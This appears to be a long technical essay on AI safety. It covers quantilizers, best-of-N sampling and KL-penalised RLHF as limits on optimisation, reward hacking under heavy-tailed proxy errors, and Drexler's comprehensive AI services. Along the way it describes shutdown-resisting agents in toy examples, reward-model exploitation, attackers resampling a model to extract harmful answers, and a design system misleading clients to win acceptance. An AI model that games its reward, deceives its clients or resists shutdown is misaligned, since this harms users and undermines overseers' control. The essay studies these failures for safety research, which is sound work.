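The inequality holds in every row with n = 2. The last row shows that the base distribution itself favours survival, since two of the three outcomes involve surviving. Raising q towards 1 therefore doesn't remove the tendency towards survival.

"Power" here means the ability to reach many outcomes, and "most" is a count of reassigned utility functions, not an estimate of which ones designers would choose. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems fail to establish the version of instrumental convergence that the case for existential risk needs. Pac-Man keeps its options open by avoiding the ghost, but this takes nothing from anyone and is very different from disempowering humanity.

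The uniform base is an even bigger restriction for quantilizers. Taylor's proposal relies on a trusted base that makes some outcomes much less likely than others. The proof fails for such a base, because swapping two outcomes' utilities no longer swaps their probabilities. Suppose the people behind the base distribution accept being switched off 99% of the time, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 99 ways of resisting. A 0.1-quantilizer then resists at most 10% of the time under any utility function, so every variant favours accepting.

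Stronger selection weakens this protection. If all 100 outcomes have different utilities, a 0.01-quantilizer favours resisting for half of the variants, and a 0.001-quantilizer for 95% of them. A maximiser would resist for 99%.

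## Quantilizer-like methods in language models

Developers of language models already use methods that resemble quantilization. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so it can serve as a base distribution. The proxy utility comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements to predict which responses people will prefer. One of these methods has a version of Taylor's guarantee, although developers adopted them all to get better responses.

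### Best-of-N

Best-of-N works as follows:

1. Draw N responses to the same prompt from the base model.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times the probability of getting it in a single draw. If γ(y) is the base probability of response y, and P_N(y) is the probability that best-of-N returns it, then

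$$P_N(y) \le N\,\gamma(y)$$

Best-of-N has the same cap as a quantilizer, with N in place of 1/q. The same guarantee therefore holds, so for any unmodelled cost that is never negative, the expected cost of best-of-N is at most N times the base model's.

Within that cap, best-of-N distributes probability differently. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution for the case in which no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y when all N draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

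$$P_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

If each response is improbable, best-of-N sampling makes one at percentile u about N·u^(N−1) times as likely. With N = 10, the best responses become ten times as likely, those at the 90th percentile about 3.9 times, and those at the median about 0.02 times. A 0.1-quantilizer makes everything in the top 10% ten times as likely and discards the rest, whereas best-of-10 returns a response from outside the top 10% about 35% of the time.

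Best-of-n sampling is very easy to run, but it gets less proxy utility than a quantilizer with the same worst-case cost, as the optimality theorem implies. With the thousand equally likely actions used earlier, best-of-10 has an expected proxy utility of 909.6, compared with 950.5 for a 0.1-quantilizer.

Researchers usually describe how far best-of-N moves from the base model by its KL divergence, which is the average, over the new distribution P, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each response has become:

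$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \gamma) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{\gamma(y)}$$

For best-of-N, this is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 1.40 for N = 10. (These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat.) Many papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when N is small enough that the same response rarely comes up twice.

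A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.30. It has the same cap as best-of-10 but a larger KL divergence, so the two measures can give different answers about which method stays closer to its base.

### KL-penalised training

Best-of-N costs N times as much computation for every response. Developers can avoid this by changing the model itself, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train the model to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

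$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \gamma)$$

Here π is the trained model's distribution, U(y) is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π reweights the base exponentially:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \gamma(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

This has no fixed cap like 1/q, because how much more likely a response becomes depends on its score. Suppose one response has a base probability of one in a million, every other response scores 0, and β is 1.

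| Score of the rare response | Its probability under the KL-penalised optimum | Under a 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| 15 | 77% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.01% |

Quantilizers and best-of-N use only the ranking of the scores, so a response that is hugely overrated is no more likely to be chosen than one overrated just enough to rank first. Limiting the range of scores would also cap how much KL-penalised training can raise a response's probability, but the cap would be loose. If the highest and lowest scores differ by R, no response becomes more than e^(R/β) times as likely, which is about 485 million times when R/β is 20.

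Limiting the KL divergence directly does little to stop rare responses from becoming much more likely, because the divergence is an average over responses. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 1% makes it ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. That is less than the 0.19 for best-of-2, which can't make any response more than twice as likely.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

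A small KL divergence can also permit an enormous proxy score with no real improvement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. If scores have a heavy-tailed distribution, then for any target M and any KL limit above zero, another distribution within that limit has an average score above M.

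Suppose, for example, that a score above t has a base probability of 1/t³. If a model produced scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, up from one in a billion, its average score would rise by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produced scores above a million in one response out of 100,000, the average would again rise by at least about 10, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

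If the extreme scores are errors, the true utility barely changes, because the model behaves like its base model in all but one response out of 100,000 and the exceptions are not especially good. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although they prove only that optimising brings no benefit. It would cause harm only if the overrated responses were themselves harmful.

A quantilizer would limit that harm, but it wouldn't recover the lost benefit. Another of their theorems covers a system that, like a quantilizer, draws from the base distribution but accepts only samples that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true utility approaches the base average as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors.

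With independent light-tailed errors, the results are much better. If true utility has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested whether real reward models have heavy or light tails. They examined a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, and separately used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat.

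The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could sample from the top 1.6 in a million ordinary responses.

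These measurements are reassuring about a specific failure in two models, but they are measurements of scores, and the theorems are about errors. The search also covered only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences. Leo Gao and colleagues had already found in 2023 that optimising hard against small reward models eventually made responses worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think it happened because the errors aren't independent of quality.

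One of their examples shows how little the reward model's errors need to depend on quality for hard selection to fail. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and the reward model is accurate for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error than from an excellent response, so hard selection returns mediocre responses.

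A bounded reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it has a drawback when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. A trading system with a clipped reward, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Penalties between KL and a quantilizer

Other penalties treat large increases in likelihood more severely than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order α is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \gamma) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\,\gamma(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

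As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response has become more likely. A quantilizer limits this logarithm to log(1/q). For best-of-N, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the divergence for every α, and this bound approaches log N as α grows.

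Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work out the best policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, there is a threshold t such that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\gamma(y)} \;\propto\; \big(U(y) - t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where the subscript + means that responses scoring below t get zero. At α = 2, the weight rises in a straight line above the threshold. As α grows, the exponent goes to zero and every response above the threshold gets the same weight, which makes the policy a quantilizer. Quantilizers and KL-penalised policies are therefore the two ends of one family.

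Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any α above 1, limiting the divergence also limits how far the average proxy score can rise, provided that the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition allows many heavy tails but not the 1/t³ tail in the example above. The theorem doesn't show that the true reward improves.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with both kinds of penalty. To create heavy tails, they raised the proxy scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping each score's sign. As a substitute for the true reward, they used scores from a stronger reward model that was not used in training. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as the language model moved away from its base model. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. Raising the proxy scores to a power in this way doesn't change their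 order, so it would not have affected best-of-N or a quantilizer.

The experiment gave every penalty the same weight, and Rényi divergence never decreases as α increases, so the higher-order penalties were also stricter overall. This weakens the comparison, because some of their stability may come from the added strictness rather than from a better kind of restraint.

In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from faults in the reward model itself. The team trained a model to attack a larger reward model directly, using token sequences that could be nonsensical. With the KL penalty, scores from the attacked reward model kept rising, while scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise together and then stabilise.

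### When more samples make the response worse

Best-of-N can also select too hard. The thousand-action example, in which only the top-scoring action has a hidden cost, shows the usual pattern.

| N | Expected proxy utility | Expected cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| 10 | 909.6 | 10.0 | 899.6 |
| 31 | 969.2 | 30.5 | 938.7 |
| 100 | 990.6 | 95.2 | 895.4 |
| 1,000 | 999.4 | 632.3 | 367.1 |

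True value peaks at N = 31 and then falls, while the proxy keeps improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this peak the hacking threshold. "Inference time" is when a model is in use, after training.

Their main theorem states that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once. They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the lower-scoring half of responses, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 up to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. The average is then 0.51 at N = 1, 0.10 at N = 10, 0.62 at N = 100 and 0.37 at N = 10,000, so it reverses twice. The claim does hold when the true reward rises and then falls with the proxy score, which is the case that concerns them most. Despite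 the theorem's title, a decline is not inevitable, since the true reward may keep rising.

Khalaf and colleagues propose finding the threshold with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores and looks for the selection strength at which the average true reward stops rising. They apply it to three methods, including best-of-N and soft best-of-N. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λU). At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. The right λ is the one at which a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true reward among the responses the method picks.

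The paper also introduces a third method, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. Designers can adjust μ continuously, and no response becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as under the base model. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method almost exactly reproduces the KL-penalised optimum, with a KL gap of at most 0.007 for the same average score.

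A capped method can imitate an uncapped one because converting raw scores to percentiles spreads them evenly. No response can be far above the rest on that scale, so when λ is large, even the exponential rule makes the top response only about λ times as likely as under the base model. Designers who want something like a quantilizer's cap from KL-penalised training could therefore train on percentiles instead of raw scores.

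In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when only the top 5% of responses had misleading proxy scores, soft best-of-N with the right λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at about N = 50.

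A more realistic test used small reward models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. A larger reward model supplied the labels and stood in for the true reward. Each small model then selected among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. In runs where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was not to select at all.

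HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward, whereas Taylor's guarantee is for designers who know nothing about the hidden costs. The samples might come from an evaluator that developers could afford to run once but not for every response. They would show common faults like padding or flattery but, like Gillen's test examples, would reveal little about very rare disasters.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts selection strength for each prompt without using true scores. It estimates the shape of the upper tail from the proxy scores of the sampled responses, then selects aggressively when high scores are rare and cautiously when many responses score near the maximum. The paper calls the second case heavy-tailed, which is not the sense used above. It reports improvements over fixed rules in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, proxy scores alone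 can't show whether a cluster of high scores comes from good responses or from errors, so the method relies on an assumption about which is more likely.

### Discounting unusual responses

A reward model tends to be least reliable on responses unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtract a penalty for strangeness before choosing the best of N. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When its prediction is badly wrong, the response is probably unusual, so the selection rule uses

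$$U_{\text{cautious}}(y) = U(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y)$$

where α(y) is the squared prediction error and λ is the weight of the penalty. This is a form of pessimism, which means acting on a low estimate of the reward when the estimate is uncertain.

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of reasoning problems with known answers. They had trained the small network only on responses to problems from the first set, GSM8K. Each cell of the table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

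| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. But on the two sets the small network had not trained on, the best rule was to choose the most typical response without using the reward model. The reward model was a poor guide on those sets, so these results are better evidence for avoiding strange responses than for combining caution with optimisation.

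The weight of the penalty also affects accuracy. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Developers would need some problems with known answers to choose the weight well.

Yu and colleagues designed their penalty partly in response to methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to the base. They argue that these methods are too conservative because all unusual responses are penalised equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. A quantilizer is open to the same criticism. But the two approaches are compatible, because the cautious rule still returns one of N draws, so it can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, whatever score it uses.

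### A robot with a faulty simulator

Tests on language models mostly measure quality. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) also measured safety violations, using simulated robots. Their system used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before each short movement, the system drew up to 75 candidates, predicted the result of each in a simulator, and chose the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to the simulator, such as 10 cm of noise in the positions of objects.

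Across all 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, safe completions reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. Selection therefore helped on average even with a faulty proxy, but the proxy's faults removed much of the benefit, especially the reduction in violations.

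Results got worse on some groups of tasks. In one group, which involved simulated human hands and a simulated arm that responded too strongly to commands, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, and the groups were chosen because they showed the problem clearly.

A count of unsafe movements that the simulator had predicted to be safe is more informative. To isolate them, the team reused the same sets of candidates and excluded every movement with a predicted violation. With noisy positions, the rule chose 95 such movements from sets of 5 candidates and 161 from sets of 75. No filter based on the simulator's predictions could have removed them. The count grew far less than the cap, which rose by a factor of 15, because the cap describes the worst case.

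Soft selection, which chooses less sharply among candidates, helped a little. With 75 candidates, it increased safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% for an arm that responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% for one that responded too strongly. The gain was about one percentage point when positions were noisy. The team also tried adjusting the relative weights of safety and progress, following *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which fits the weights of several scoring models to samples of the true reward. This raised safe completions to 86% in the group with human hands but made results worse across the tasks with a weakly responding arm.

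The robot could also make 40 separate selections in an episode. The factors could multiply across them, so a cap of 75 on each would barely limit a harm that develops over the whole episode. Language models can have the same problem. Some systems pick the best of several continuations for each block of text, which Beirami and colleagues note can achieve similar results with a tenth as many samples. But choosing the best of 10 for each of five blocks could make a complete response up to 100,000 times as likely, whereas choosing the best of 10 complete responses could make it at most 10 times as likely.

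### How far these methods are quantilizers

Like a quantilizer, best-of-N sampling caps how likely any response can become, at N times its probability under the original model. But a quantilizer also needs a trusted base distribution, and nobody has shown that a language model's harmful responses are rare enough for a given N. Attackers exploit this by sampling repeatedly and keeping the most harmful response. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, the response the attacker scores as most harmful out of 1,000 will be dangerous 63% of the time. The cap offers no protection here, because 1,000 times a probability of 1 in 1,000 is 100%.

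The cap is relative to the model that developers sample from, which has usually had further training. Suppose KL-penalised training raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a billion to 1%, as in the earlier example. Best-of-10 can then raise it to nearly 10%, almost 100 million times its original probability. Developers also train models on the winners of best-of-N, as Meta did for Llama 2. The winners' distribution then becomes the next base, and the training adds errors that the cap doesn't cover.

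Training a model to be a quantilizer might avoid some of these problems, but there is no established way to do it. The research organisation Forethought has proposed making AI systems risk-averse, so that they would prefer a safe payment to a rebellion that might fail. When a reader brought up quantilizers, a co-author of the proposal replied that the idea was similar in spirit, but that how to train one "is an open problem". The risk-averse systems Forethought proposes can still maximise expected utility, as long as each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. But a quantilizer has to choose at random among responses it ranks differently, and ordinary reward training gives a model no incentive to do that.

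Developers would also find it hard to check whether training has respected the cap. They can estimate KL divergence from a modest number of samples because it is an average, but the response whose likelihood increased most may never appear in those samples. If training raised a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, the response would be a million times as likely, but 10,000 samples would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Running a quantilizer by sampling from a fixed base model avoids this problem but requires about 1/q draws for every response.

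## How AI services are meant to add up to general intelligence

Whereas a quantilizer limits how hard a system searches for a high score, Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) limits each system's task.

### What a service is

An AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A client, which may be a person or another program, sets the task. Planning a route for a delivery van is a service. So is driving the van, although it requires making decisions in the world from minute to minute.

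A route planner receives a list of addresses, returns a route, and its task is done. A unified agent with the goal of making a delivery company profitable would set itself one task after another, and no result would complete its job. Another van, more computing power or another year of operation could always help, so the agent would have a reason to pursue instrumental subgoals. The route planner doesn't need another year to find a route, and its designers can penalize it for using extra computing time.

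The definition of a service covers what a system does for its client, not how it works. Software engineers routinely separate the two so that one component can use another without depending on its internal workings. Drexler does the same so that his model doesn't depend on any particular AI technology. The drawback is that calling a system a service gives no information about how it produces its results.

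### Translation

Drexler's main example is machine translation. A translation system is a function that takes a string of text in one language and returns a string in another:

$$f : \text{text} \to \text{text}$$

A translation system could draw on more knowledge than any person has. Knowing chemistry would help it translate a chemistry textbook, and understanding people's motives would help it translate a novel. However much it knew, its task would still end when it had translated the last sentence. In a 2018 talk, Drexler offered translation as a paradigm example of a system that could be superintelligent without being an agent.

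Translation systems had started to develop in this direction when Drexler wrote. In 2016, Google researchers trained a single network on twelve language pairs, and it did nearly as well as the best networks trained on one pair each. Inside the network, sentences with the same meaning had similar representations regardless of language. Drexler takes this as a sign that the network represented meaning largely independently of language, which is a modest form of general knowledge applied to one narrow job.

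The argument that translation is harmless depends on how developers train the system, not on its text-to-text form, which a system that writes plans for bank robberies would share. If developers score each translation separately on its quality and the computation it used, any computation unrelated to that translation lowers the score. The choice of tasks still matters, because planning a bank robbery is also a bounded task, but a harmful one.

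The example translations, the scoring rule and the limits on computation together determine what the system learns to do, so nobody has to write a formal definition of translation. The scoring rule is still a proxy utility, so a system can learn to produce fluent sentences that misstate the original. Bounding the task limits how far such errors can spread but doesn't remove them.

### Building a system and using it

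Drexler thinks that learning and solving problems are separate abilities, so a very intelligent machine would not have to keep changing as it acted. People easily conflate the two because they learn while they work. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve those problems.

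Machine learning normally separates training from use. A development process trains the system, and users then run a version that can stay unchanged after release. Self-driving cars show why this is often better. A car that learned only from its own trips would learn slowly, whereas a central development service can pool data from millions of miles of driving a day, train an improved version, test it and send it to every car.

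Separating development from use helps with safety because developers can test the same software that people will use. It also means that a translation system doesn't need to be able to build AI systems, and the system that builds it doesn't need to be able to translate. Building a translation system is a bounded task, which starts with examples and a budget and ends with a trained network.

A fixed program can still behave differently over time if it keeps notes or reads its own earlier output. Developers who want stable behaviour therefore have to control what the system remembers as well as what it learns. One simple method Drexler lists is restarting the system from a saved state, so that it loses whatever it picked up during the last task.

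### How services combine

Services can use other services. A service that designs aircraft might call one that simulates airflow, which in turn calls one that solves equations. Drexler compares this to how companies work. No one at a chemical manufacturer needs to master all of organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations, because people can learn and apply each mostly without the others. The managers who coordinate the specialists need only some of what each specialist knows.

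He also cites a translation network that Google researchers built in 2017. It contained thousands of small sub-networks of identical design, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the sub-networks specialised in different features of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them these roles. This is good evidence that specialisation is efficient, but weaker evidence for separate services, because the researchers trained all the sub-networks together as parts of one network.

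A large task needs an orchestrator, the component that splits the task, assigns the parts to services and combines the results. In CAIS the orchestrator is another service. Like any other service, it receives a task and returns a result, and it can be a fixed program with a budget.

To assign a part, the orchestrator has to find a suitable service. Drexler suggests representing both tasks and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, positioned so that each task lies close to the services that can do it. A standard measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of task t and service s:

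$$\text{sim}(t, s) = \frac{t \cdot s}{\lVert t \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}$$

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As a toy example, suppose one number stands for translation and the other for chemistry, and the task is to translate a chemical patent.

| | Vector | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task: translate a chemical patent | (0.8, 0.6) | |
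| General translator | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Translator for scientific texts | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Predictor of molecular properties | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

The orchestrator would choose the scientific translator. Real systems use vectors of tens to thousands of numbers, which they learn from data. The search is fast even in a huge catalogue. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the hundred nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds. The hard part is arranging the vectors so that closeness predicts good performance, which requires records of how well services have done on similar tasks.

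### Making new services

Clients will ask for services that a catalogue lacks, however many it contains. For example, a library might want to transcribe ledgers in a medieval script that no service can read. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of tasks, and this request falls in a gap between the tiles.

Another layer of services builds the ordinary ones. One of them might train a general handwriting reader on a few hundred transcribed pages so that it could read the script. If that failed, a broader and more expensive service could try new network designs, training methods and sources of data. The first ledger would then take much longer than usual, but the new reader would be added to the catalogue, so the next ledger would be quick.

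This layer makes the services comprehensive. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In CAIS, the whole collection of services has that ability, so no single service needs to be able to do everything. In his talk, he said that the C in CAIS serves the same purpose as the G in AGI, or artificial general intelligence. He avoided the term AGI because people usually take it to mean an agent.

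"Comprehensive" here mainly means that AI services cover more and more tasks. At any time there will be some tasks that no service can do, but the claim is that these gaps get smaller and quicker to fill. That claim depends on the services that build new services working for every kind of task. The ledgers are a favourable case because scholars can supply correct transcriptions to learn from.

Turning a vague request into a working service takes several steps, and Drexler treats each as a task for AI:

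- interpret the request, and ask about anything unclear
- predict what people would object to
- propose a design, then build and test it
- monitor the system in use, and upgrade it.

Some of these services would be given opposing tasks. One might propose a design while others look for faults in it, much as companies hire outsiders to try to break into their systems.

### Recursive improvement without a system that rewrites itself

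In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation designing a better one. Later writers often pictured this as a single agent rewriting its own program. Drexler accepts that such an explosion is possible but argues that it needs no such agent. His argument has two premises:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate every human task, a few at a time.
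2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.

It follows that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research. Better AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI. This improvement is recursive, but it happens across the technology as a whole. For example, a program that designs networks might improve the components of a program that tests them, and the testing program might then help engineers replace the design program, without either program modifying itself.

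In 2019, Drexler could already point to search programs that designed parts of neural networks, chose training settings and discovered new training rules, sometimes with better results than human experts. People still had to define the options the programs searched.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the first premise already contains most of what a sceptic would dispute. The argument also doesn't establish how fast the process would go. If a round of research takes ten weeks of human work and AI does nine of those weeks' work almost instantly, each round takes one week, which is ten times as fast. Automating half of the remaining work makes it twenty times as fast. Progress could therefore accelerate most sharply near the end, when few human steps remain, unless another constraint, such as the computing time for experiments, limits it.

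Drexler argues that people can oversee a process this fast without slowing it down. He distinguishes three roles for them. Participants do some of the research themselves, which can delay it. Others guide the research by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it by watching what the systems produce and what resources they use. Guidance and monitoring need not cause delays, because they can happen outside the research cycle. He applies this only to basic research, such as better training methods, and expects people to stay closely involved in building the applications that affect the world.

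This shows that oversight need not slow research down, but not that it would work. If a research cycle took an hour and the monitors met once a week, there would be 168 rounds of changes between meetings. Drexler leaves open what the monitors should look for and how they should intervene.

### An engineering project, step by step

Engineering design is a harder case than translation. A good design system has to understand the physical world, plan, and talk to people about what they want, and those are the abilities that make a unified agent dangerous. Drexler divides the work among separate components. The table follows his scheme and shows generating and testing designs separately.

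| Component | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational interface | Speech, sketches, references to earlier designs | An informal description of what the client wants |
| Specification service | The informal description | Formal objectives and constraints |
| Design generator | The specification, with useful parts from a library | Candidate designs |
| Simulator and scorer | Candidate designs | Predicted performance and scores |
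| Design library | Successful new designs | Indexed solutions for later projects |
| Screening service | Finished designs from competing systems | A comparison of those that pass |

Suppose a town wants a footbridge. The residents say it must suit wheelchairs and look like the old one, and they answer the interface's questions about floods and cyclists. The specification service turns their answers into a width, a maximum slope, a load and a budget. It also translates the specification back into everyday terms, so that the residents can see what they would be committing to. The generator and simulator then work through thousands of designs, using the scores from each batch to improve the next.

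People make choices throughout the process. They decide what to ask for, and can change their request once the first designs show what it would cost. At the end they might see a cheap steel bridge, a handsome timber one that needs more maintenance, and a concrete one that would survive the worst floods. The system can offer the best design for each trade-off and let the town choose, so it doesn't need a measure of how much the town values beauty relative to money. Drexler regards this involvement as part of the service, because a good design has to take its users into account.

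Residents will forget to mention some things they care about. To fill such gaps, Drexler proposes a model that predicts human approval and disapproval, trained on sources such as news, law and fiction. It might predict that people would object to a design that requires felling the oldest tree in town, even if nobody had mentioned the tree. But the approval model is another proxy, and a powerful design generator could find plans that the model wrongly predicts people will like.

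The system might also steer the town's choice. Suppose a bridge would be worth £10 million to the town if built. With an honest description, the town has a 50% chance of accepting it, and with one that leaves out the maintenance, 90%. If developers score the system on what happens in the world, it does best by maximising

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{description}) \times V(\text{design})$$

which is £5 million for the honest description and £9 million for the misleading one. Drexler's solution is to score advice by its value on the condition that the client accepts it, V(design) alone. Both descriptions then score £10 million, so the system gains nothing by misleading the town. It gains nothing by being honest either, so somebody still has to check the description. Drexler warns that competition for customers may favour appealing advice over accurate advice anyway.

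After construction, the developers receive reports on how the bridge performs and use them to improve the design services. No component has the job of improving itself or maximising a score for the state of the world. Drexler also points out that a single agent designing the bridge would have to do the same subtasks. Combining them in one system would hide the steps without simplifying the work.

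The example shows that people could divide a complex planning task into bounded parts and keep the main decisions for themselves. It does not show whether the parts could still come to behave like an agent when connected.

### The forecast, the advice and the place of agents

Drexler forecasts that AI development will continue as it was going in 2019, with developers automating more of their own work and producing more kinds of task-focused systems, until these services cover nearly everything. He sees no point on this path where progress would require a unified agent, and he advises developers to stay on it deliberately.

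He considers it fortunate that the forecast and the advice agree, since developers are more likely to follow safety advice if they can do so without slowing down. But the forecast and the advice need different evidence. A survey of AI products could support the forecast without showing that services are safe.

Drexler's forecast also allows for unified agents. Services that can build any AI system can build a dangerous one, and he thinks that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. But he claims that very capable services will exist before unified agents do, or easily could.

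CAIS includes less dangerous agents from the start. In his talk, Drexler said he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, plans how to reach them and interacts with the world. Autonomous cars, which people want, fit that description. In CAIS, such agents are products that provide services, whereas older accounts put an agent at the centre of AI development.

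Drexler deliberately chose a difficult example, warfare. Commanders might want AI agents to carry out tactics faster than any person could. Strategy develops more slowly, so commanders could ask a planning service for options with different trade-offs among military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion, and then choose for themselves. The tactical agents could be extremely capable and still have bounded tasks.

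### After large language models

In 2023, Drexler reconsidered the report in light of large language models. He thought its abstract picture fitted the new situation well, although the technology was very different from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

His explanation was that general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers can take one broad model and fit it to a task with further training, or just with instructions. The result is still a service, but it is limited in a different way. The 2019 report claimed that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because unused abilities cost money and optimisation would remove them. But a language model working as a translator can often plan a route as well, so its limits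 have to come from its instructions, the information it receives and the actions it has permission to take.

Drexler also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that putting every ability into one system would be harder than building many systems. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had supposed. A language model need not have goals of its own, but with the wrong prompt it could play the part of an AI that wants to conquer the world, and the plans it wrote in that role might be usable. He still saw no good reason to build powerful unified agents, but he expected people to do it.

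He also moved away from the flat catalogue in which any task could go to any service. He now preferred what he called an open agency, an organisation of AI systems and people with fairly stable roles. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of two years of essays that he had published by January 2026, describes how one would handle a large project:

1. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise each other's.
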